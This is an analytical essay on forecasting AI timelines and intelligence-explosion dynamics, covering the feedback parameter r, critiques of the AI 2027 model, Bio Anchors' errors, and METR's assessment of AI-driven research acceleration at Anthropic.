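Coval and colleagues recommend treating such parameters as uncertain. In the five-loan example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the correlation is 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is 0.8. The chance that the top slice loses money is then about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 4,400, and most of that risk comes from the possibility that the correlation is 0.8.

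### What carries over to AI forecasts

AI forecasters face a similar problem when they run Monte Carlo simulations. Suppose a model divides the path to superhuman AI into four stages. Each takes two years on average, with a standard deviation of one year, and the errors follow a bell curve. The expected total is eight years, but the spread depends on whether the stages tend to run early or late together.

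| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of finishing within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 1 | 4.0 years | 16% |

A forecaster who draws the four stage lengths independently is using the top row. In many runs, a slow stage offsets a fast one. But a fall in investment could slow all four stages by reducing both computing power and the number of researchers, and a forecaster who is generally too optimistic about AI may underestimate the length of every stage. Errors like these add up instead of cancelling, so independent draws make very early and very late dates look too unlikely.

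Shared errors don't always widen the range, though. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation subtracts one from both future and present uplift, then divides the first result by the second. If both results are too high by a factor of two, the ratio is still 19 and the forecast date doesn't change. Modellers therefore have to work out which inputs share a cause and which way each one moves the date. Davidson's simulation already links two of its inputs, the training requirement for human-level AI and the gap below it.

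AI companies could also make forecasting models less accurate by changing their behaviour, as the mortgage lenders did. If training on checkable tasks raises test scores faster than usefulness in other work, a model fitted to the earlier relationship between scores and usefulness will predict automation too early. Forecasters can check for this by comparing test scores with records of real work, as Naam did.

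Other parts of the story don't apply to AI forecasts. In the four-stage example, the expected date is eight years away in every row, so a wrong correlation hardly affects a median date, whereas an AAA rating depended entirely on the probability of an extreme outcome. Also, nobody can mass-produce AI milestones to exploit a flaw in a timelines model. Banks could design securities to just pass the agencies' tests, so the securities they built in the largest numbers were the ones the models overrated most.

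AI modellers publish their work, but Fitch, one of the rating agencies, also let anyone download a spreadsheet version of its CDO model. Publishing a model helps only if someone with a reason to find its faults examines it, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* model, and if its users then act on the findings.

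## Whether the data can settle the shape of an AI takeoff

The credit models went wrong largely because of one number that nobody could measure well. Takeoff models also depend heavily on a hard-to-measure number, which researchers call *r*. It compares how much extra research effort speeds up progress with how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In these models, self-improving AI speeds up without limit if *r* is above 1, and its growth gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

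### The feedback law

Most of these models borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let *E* be research effort:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *S* halves its growth rate unless effort increases.

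Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *S* and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. The ratio λ/β is *r*. When *r* is above 1, *S* reaches infinity after a finite time:

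years to infinity = 1 ÷ (β × (*r* − 1) × initial growth rate)

The table shows how many times better the software becomes when β = 1 and the initial growth rate is 1.1 a year, which would triple *S* in a year if it stayed constant.

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 38 | never |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 81 | never |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 12 | 330 | after 9.1 years |
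| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 40,000 | after 4.5 years |

The four cases differ by a factor of about a thousand after four years but by only about 25% after one, so an observer with a year of data would have to measure software progress very accurately to tell them apart. Even the case that fades gives a 38-fold improvement in four years, so a value of *r* below 1 doesn't imply slow progress.

### What the infinity means

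Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. The equation must stop applying before the date at which it predicts infinite capability. Chips can do only a limited amount of work, and the data needed to train some skills may run out. As software gets close to such a limit, improvements get harder to find, *r* falls below 1, and growth levels off. The equation would still be useful if it held until software had improved a thousandfold.

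Ord's main objection is that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. A company has to design, train and deploy an AI before that AI can help build the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. A finite number of cycles can only produce a finite improvement, however much AI gains in each. Growth can therefore reach infinity by a given date only if the cycles shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit before it. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on the faster computers need half as long for each further doubling. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years.

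Real generation times probably have a minimum, since it takes time to run experiments and train an AI. In that case, Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while and then settle into a very fast exponential before levelling off. This could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace, even with no further acceleration.

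Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a related result for a version of the feedback law in which new software takes a fixed time to deploy. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents *S* from reaching infinity. Growth is still extreme, because with *r* at about 1.39 and a three-month delay, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months.

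### Estimating *r* from the past

While people do the research, *E* depends on the number of researchers. If *S* grows at a steady rate, the gain from hiring more of them must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *S*. Rearranging gives:

*r* = growth rate of *S* ÷ growth rate of *E*

If software efficiency and research staff both grow 2.5-fold a year, *r* is 1.

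*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from the history of computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. With the settings in the table above, 0.83 gives no explosion, 1.26 gives infinity after 3.5 years, and 1.89 gives infinity after one year. Only the uncertainty range for language models lies entirely above 1.

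Tadepalli also objects to the feedback law itself, because it lets the quantity of researchers replace their quality. The law implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, AI must become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human work will slow down the rest. It must also need less compute to run, or a company will have to spread a fixed supply of chips over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

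To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli combined METR's time-horizon trend with the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. At that rate, AI takes over tasks about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, though the 95% range is 0.6 to 8.2 times. Tadepalli assumes that the 60% figure applies to tasks of every length above a minimum, including tasks much longer than any METR has timed.

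The cost of running AI is more likely to prevent an explosion. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and Tadepalli compared this with four estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown. Each estimate alone would give a different *r*.

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running AI that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
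| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

For the estimate in the bottom row, researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Efficiency therefore improved quickly partly because companies kept increasing their computing power, which they couldn't do in an explosion driven by software alone. The price data in the top row measure the right quantity, the cost of running AI, but they cover a small set of AIs over less than two years.

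Pooling the four estimates gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and therefore warns against reading this share as a probability. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from how they combine with efficiency growth. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency growth better would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than improving everything else in the model.

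### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

All these estimates of *r* attribute software progress to researchers alone, although the researchers were also getting many more chips for their experiments. Suppose that computing power for experiments grew fourfold a year and contributed as much as staff did. The combined research input would then have grown at a rate of about 1.1 a year instead of 0.86, which lowers *r* from 1.07 to about 0.8. If the supply of chips then stays fixed, only half of that input can keep growing, and the figure that has to exceed 1 falls to about 0.4.

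Even this calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Above 1, adding researchers alone can keep speeding up research. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and AI multiplies the research workforce by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of 1.98, and adding more researchers could never raise that factor above 2. With an elasticity of 2, research speeds up by a factor of about 30.

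Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, but their results depended on how they specified the model. According to Tadepalli, the results range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. The elasticity is hard to estimate from historical data because leading companies expanded both their staff and their computing power. No company has had 100 times the usual number of researchers per chip, which is the situation a takeoff model has to describe. Tadepalli's own model leaves out chips for experiments, which the paper calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

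A shortage of chips might also be temporary. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research, and between research and the economy that pays for it. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Software feedback too weak to cause explosive growth by itself could therefore be strong enough when combined with better chips and higher spending. But modellers then need to estimate several feedback strengths, and the evidence for those outside software is even less direct.

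### The shrinking doublings in *AI 2027*

The curve of shrinking doublings in the 2025 model behind *AI 2027* also reaches infinity. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes, doubles after 4.5 months, and then takes 10% less time for each further doubling. All the doublings together take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

This sum does not include the starting horizon, which explains titotal's result for a starting horizon of one nanosecond. The formula gives complex numbers for dates after it reaches infinity.

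Written as a function of time, the horizon is:

horizon after *t* months = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

The feedback law produces exactly this shape when β is 1 and *r* is about 1.15. But the forecasters included the curve for other reasons and added the effect of AI's help with research separately, so the model bent the trend upwards twice. The "exponential" alternative, to which they also gave about 40%, bent upwards too once they added AI's help.

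The forecasters therefore needed some other reason for the doublings to speed up. One they gave was that the delay between training an AI and releasing it had shrunk, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. Titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. If older AIs existed long before their release, the time between one AI and the next was longer than the time between their releases, so recent progress was slower than it looked. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

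They also argued that moving from one-week to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-hour to one-week tasks. That may be true for people, but Titotal doubts that it holds for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long projects.

Neither argument gives a figure of 10%, so the data would have to determine the choice of curve. To test whether they could, titotal fitted two curves to the 11 time horizons that METR had published. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, while the other bent upwards more gently. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fitted the data almost equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

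Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the case for shrinking doubling times gets stronger as tasks get longer, because an AI that can do a 100-year task should need few new skills for a 1,000-year task. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but thought the gentler one less plausible. With the model's original settings, though, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company could hardly train a new AI in that time, and this part of the model is supposed to exclude any help from AIs doing research.

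An infinite time horizon also needn't mean infinite ability. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that average becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. A curve for time horizons could therefore reach infinity without an explosion in the speed of research.

### Differences between the write-up and the code

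Titotal also applied the formula for AI's help with research to past years. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to about 1.1, in line with that estimate, without noticing that their formula gave earlier values below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. A formula in which the human contribution stays constant and only AI's contribution grows avoids this mistake, and the group's later uplift method works that way. Anyone could have run Titotal's check before the forecast came out, because it needed no future data.

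The forecasters' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", had another problem. It began by estimating when AI would match the best human score, about 1.5, on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to AI's scores, with a ceiling of 2.0 that the forecasters had chosen. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, the curve levelled off near the current scores. The forecasters rejected this result because METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0, about twice the fitted ceiling. They were right to reject it, but this means the ceiling came from their own knowledge rather than the data.

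The simulation used dates that forecasters had entered in the code, not the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best human score. One forecaster had entered August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal first claimed the authors had left this input out of the write-up, then withdrew the charge after finding it in a table, but still thought readers would assume the dates came from the curve. The authors said they had adjusted the fit by judgement and agreed to explain this more clearly.

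After the RE-Bench step, the model used the time-horizon method for about 18 months of further progress. It then added about two years for obstacles such as working in large codebases and making the AI cheap enough. The forecasters estimated the delay from each obstacle directly. One estimate assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months, but on the shrinking-doubling curve the doubling time would by then have fallen to about five weeks.

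The graph that most readers saw showed a smooth curve through METR's data that no version of the model had produced. The authors posted it on their website and on social media with a caption that said each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well. When new AIs landed near the curve, some of the authors presented this as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland later compared the curve with the model's simulation runs and agreed that it did not represent them.

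### The authors' replies and changes

The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that a model restricted to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most important ones. They published a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, shortly before releasing their December 2025 model. In it, they disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the earlier model "bad". The AI Futures Project also compared its work to war games. That comparison is a good defence of writing a scenario but a weaker defence of calculating a date, because war games don't produce dates.

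Lifland had revised the model before titotal's critique appeared. The update let the 10% figure vary and moved the median dates from the two methods to 2029 and 2030, though it still gave about a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. It also let the shrinking start later, at a randomly chosen time horizon, with about a 90% chance that it would start eventually. Titotal welcomed the variation in the 10% figure but saw no evidence for the delayed start. The authors had to choose whether the curve bends immediately or later, because METR's data could not settle that either.

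Titotal showed that the forecast depended more on the forecasters' judgement than on data. Their judgement wasn't necessarily bad, but readers who trusted the forecast because of its graphs and code were mostly trusting the forecasters.

### Earlier curves that reached infinity

Researchers fitted curves of this kind long before they had AI data. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

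In their curve, population is proportional to one divided by the time remaining, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. The forecast did well for decades. Starting from three billion people in 1960, the curve gives 5.4 billion in 1990, and the actual figure was about 5.3 billion. But by then the curve was growing by 2.7% a year and the population by only about 1.7%. Comparing only the totals in 1990 would have hidden this large error in the growth rate. By 2010 the curve gave 12 billion people, and there were 7 billion.

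The curve failed because one link in the feedback broke. For most of history, a larger population produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. Ord cites Michael Kremer's finding that population growth over the past million years was roughly proportional to population size. In the twentieth century, richer people began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Two thousand years of data could not have revealed this change, because it had hardly begun. In AI, the matching link runs from better software to more research effort. It could break if research ran short of chips or companies used their AIs for other work.

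David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar curve to estimates of world economic output over about 12,000 years. He added random shocks, so the model produced a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. This is an improvement on predicting a single day, but random shocks can't represent a broken link. World output has also grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades before, whereas on the curve its growth would have sped up.

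In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were about to cause runaway growth, rather than extending a curve. These signs included accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Tests of this kind can show that a step in the predicted causal chain is failing, which a curve fitted to the total would hide for decades. But they would probably give a late warning of a software intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies before it had much effect on national statistics.

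### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could recognise an explosion under ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each one makes the next arrive sooner. They used central estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, which give an *r* of 1.39, and software that initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate, and must distinguish steady growth from one specified rate of acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

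| Each improvement raises ability by | 90% range for the explosion | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

These times are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that how early an observer can detect the acceleration depends heavily on the size of the improvements. The observer can detect it with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but remains unsure until shortly before the end if it comes in a few large jumps.

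A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues think an observer who doesn't know the initial rate would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations could rule it out. Companies also don't publish a list of their improvements, and outsiders mostly see finished products and test scores.

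Uncertainty about *r* also makes long delays more likely, because the time to infinity grows without limit as *r* approaches 1 from above. Li and colleagues used a range of 0.73 to 2.09 for *r*, taken from one published estimate, which gave a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. When *r* was above 1, the median wait was 17 months, but the wait had a 7% chance of exceeding ten years and its average was infinite. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that an explosion would follow full automation and still have no meaningful average date for it.

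Detecting an acceleration also wouldn't show how far it will go. Ord proves that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relation between ability and progress, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out that outcome. For example, AI progress could follow a curve that matches the original *AI 2027* curve except that no doubling takes less than a month. The two curves would be identical for the first 15 doublings, which would take three years and lengthen the horizon about 33,000-fold. They would separate only nine months before the original curve reached infinity.

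Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that AI companies report their generation times, the time needed to train and deploy each new AI. If generation times stopped shrinking, observers would have reason to expect steady exponential growth, even while test scores were still accelerating. That gives generation times an advantage over a curve fitted to the scores, much as birth rates would have been a better guide than total population in 1990.

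Experiments, which Ho and Whitfill have called for, could narrow the estimates further. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen research teams fewer chips and measure how much their progress slowed. That would provide direct evidence on whether researchers can replace chips, at least for moderate shortages. Better price records could also reduce the disagreement about efficiency growth. But to tell an *r* of 0.9 from one of 1.1, researchers would need to know both efficiency growth and research effort to within a few per cent, and current estimates of efficiency growth alone range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

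Measurements taken before takeoff could show that AI is speeding up research and rule out values of *r* far above or below 1. But no company has yet had AI do all of its research, so these measurements could not show whether *r* will stay above 1 once that happens.

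## How forecasts of AI progress have fared so far

Nobody can score a takeoff forecast yet, because no takeoff has happened. But forecasters also made predictions about the years before takeoff, such as how fast training runs would grow, how well AI would do on tests and how much it would speed up research. Some of those predictions can now be compared with results.

### Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

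Bio Anchors put human-level AI in the 2050s. Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. By early 2026, most forecasters who expected current methods to succeed gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's model against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Bio Anchors, and Scott Alexander uses them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to find out where that forecast went wrong.

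Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. The time needed to cross it is:

at the forecast rate: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 22 years

at the actual rate: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years

Most of the ten-year difference comes from algorithms. In the forecasts, algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, and the remaining 2.8-fold growth comes from computation itself. The table shows the effect of correcting the inputs one at a time.

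| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 22 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.7-fold (Cotra's main source) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 12 |

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on improving image classifiers but not transformative AI, which nobody had built. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment went the wrong way and added about four years to the forecast.

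The other five years came from the choice to use image classifiers. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy tasks where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. The error in computation was smaller, and arose partly because neither forecaster accounted for companies lengthening their training runs. All the errors were in the same direction, so they did not offset one another.

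With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI instead of 2043. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. The new date makes the equations look better than the original did, but it isn't a successful forecast, because Crox used data that Davidson didn't have in 2023. The 12 orders of magnitude also remain a guess. AI can now do most tasks that take a person seconds, yet it hasn't transformed the world. This rules out the lowest of the three planning horizons in Bio Anchors, but is little help in estimating how far above it the true requirement lies.

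The "actual" figure for algorithms is itself an estimate. Tadepalli's lowest measure of efficiency growth, which is the appropriate one if training runs stop growing, was 1.1-fold a year. At that rate, and with the actual growth in computation, crossing 12 orders of magnitude would take 20 years.

### One team's forecasts since April 2025

Alexander reviewed Bio Anchors more than five years after it was published. The AI Futures Project has published new forecasts every few months, so its record shows how a team using formal models responds to evidence.

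*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, set the intelligence explosion earlier than the team's median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

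| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

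The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. The published medians moved less because the forecasters had already been adding time for possible mistakes.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts most of the way back to where they had been. One reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling faster. Another was more subjective. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

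In August the team changed its dates only slightly, but it grew more confident because three methods agreed. In November all the forecasters said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. An Automated Coder normally comes first in their model, so Lifland's date for that milestone must have moved by at least two years in under three months.

Large revisions aren't a fault in themselves. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085, and someone that uncertain should expect new evidence to move their median by years. The last three revisions all went in the same direction, which could mean that the team was slow to react, but would also happen a quarter of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way.

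Kokotajlo and Lifland worked together and saw the same data, but they also disagreed about as much in August 2026 as they had in December, when their forecast dates were more than two years apart. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts for a later milestone weren't converging, Lifland agreed in a comment on the post he wrote with colleagues that this was somewhat concerning.

### Grading *AI 2027*

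The team also compared events with the scenario itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means the quantity was on schedule, and 50% means it moved half as fast as in the scenario.

Their overall figure in February 2026 was 65%, and they raised it to about 75% in July. Individual results varied a great deal:

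- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had companies worth that much in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model. Against the mistaken curve that the team had put on its graph, the pace was only 66%.
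- AI's effect on research speed was well behind, mainly because the team now thought it had overestimated that effect at the start.

The overall pace depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66% by averaging categories, but individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the AI Futures Project had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 test scores and, with them, the disappointing SWE-bench result. Part of the improvement since February may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

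The pace gives a simple forecast. *AI 2027* had an Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication:

months from April 2025 = 21 ÷ pace

At 75% this gives August 2027, and at 65%, December 2027. The blog Second Thoughts objected that much of the 65% came from test scores and data centre construction, while AI's uplift, by the team's own estimate, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Using uplift alone, the formula would give 2035. One of the scenario's creators replied that revenue, which also reflects how useful AI is, had since exceeded the prediction.

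The objection has some force, because uplift drives a takeoff. But the low figure came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's evidence to calculate a closely related quantity, the amount by which AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, and found it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either the effect had grown very quickly or the earlier estimate had been too low. In both cases, a forecaster in August did not know how much AI was helping at the time.

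The scenario's predictions were less accurate for events that depended on politics. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team found no sign that this had happened. Its prediction that Chinese AI would be about six months behind the leading American company was close, as the actual gap was about seven months.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

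The evidence that changed the team's forecasts came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased AIs, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code employees and AIs were producing. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

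METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the test scores of Anthropic's AIs have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends partly on AIs that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a factor of about 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer AIs. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, points out that someone looking only at released AIs could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace.

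The next forecast depends on whether the pace has changed or the index has made a single jump. Suppose that the index normally rises by 15 points a year and has just risen by 28. A sensible forecast for next year is another 28 points if the pace has changed, but only 15 if 13 of the points came from a single jump. The unreleased AIs are evidence for a change in pace, but there are only a few of them.

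METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Progress has sped up this much before with little help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began training AIs to reason at length before answering. A similar improvement in training methods could explain part of the latest acceleration.

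Multiplying the speed-ups from AI and from everything else gives the total speed-up. If AI accounts for a share *s* of the total on this scale, its own contribution is the total raised to the power *s*:

| Total pace compared with the past | AI's contribution if its share is 50% | AI's contribution if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
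| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

The middle row with an 80% share agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total from 1.3 to 3, so the same evidence is compatible with AI making progress a fifth faster or much more than twice as fast.

Employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, where those using the company's strongest AI said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and one person's productivity doesn't measure how fast the company progresses. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the rate of progress might only have doubled. In the feedback law used by takeoff models, that combination would put λ at about 0.28, which means extra research effort has strongly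 diminishing returns.

METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

METR's estimate of the acceleration could be too high if the index exaggerates progress by concentrating on tasks with checkable answers, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if recent growth is still speeding up, or if the index misses some of AI's growing effect on real work.

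Outsiders can't do much to settle these questions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

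That is a serious reason for secrecy, and METR has some independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their AIs. But METR's researchers disagreed about what the evidence meant, and another group can't repeat the analysis to check whose interpretation was better.

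### Why the speed-up surprised the forecasters

The AI Futures Project's forecasters looked for faults in both the parameters and the equations of their August model to explain why it had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, but they reached no firm conclusion.

AI may have become better at choosing research directions than they had assumed. In the simulation runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised one of the forecasting model's research-taste parameters from 2.1 to 2.3 because of this work, but the team wasn't using research taste to forecast the Automated Coder.

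Another possibility is that each point on the capability index now adds more to research speed than earlier points did, even if the index is growing at the same rate. An AI that can do all but one step of an experiment may save little time, and a small improvement that lets it do the remaining step could save a lot.

The model was also using old data. In August, Halstead wrote that its projections of spending and other inputs hadn't been updated since December, and that a rumoured backlog of improvements in training might lead to unusually fast progress in 2026.

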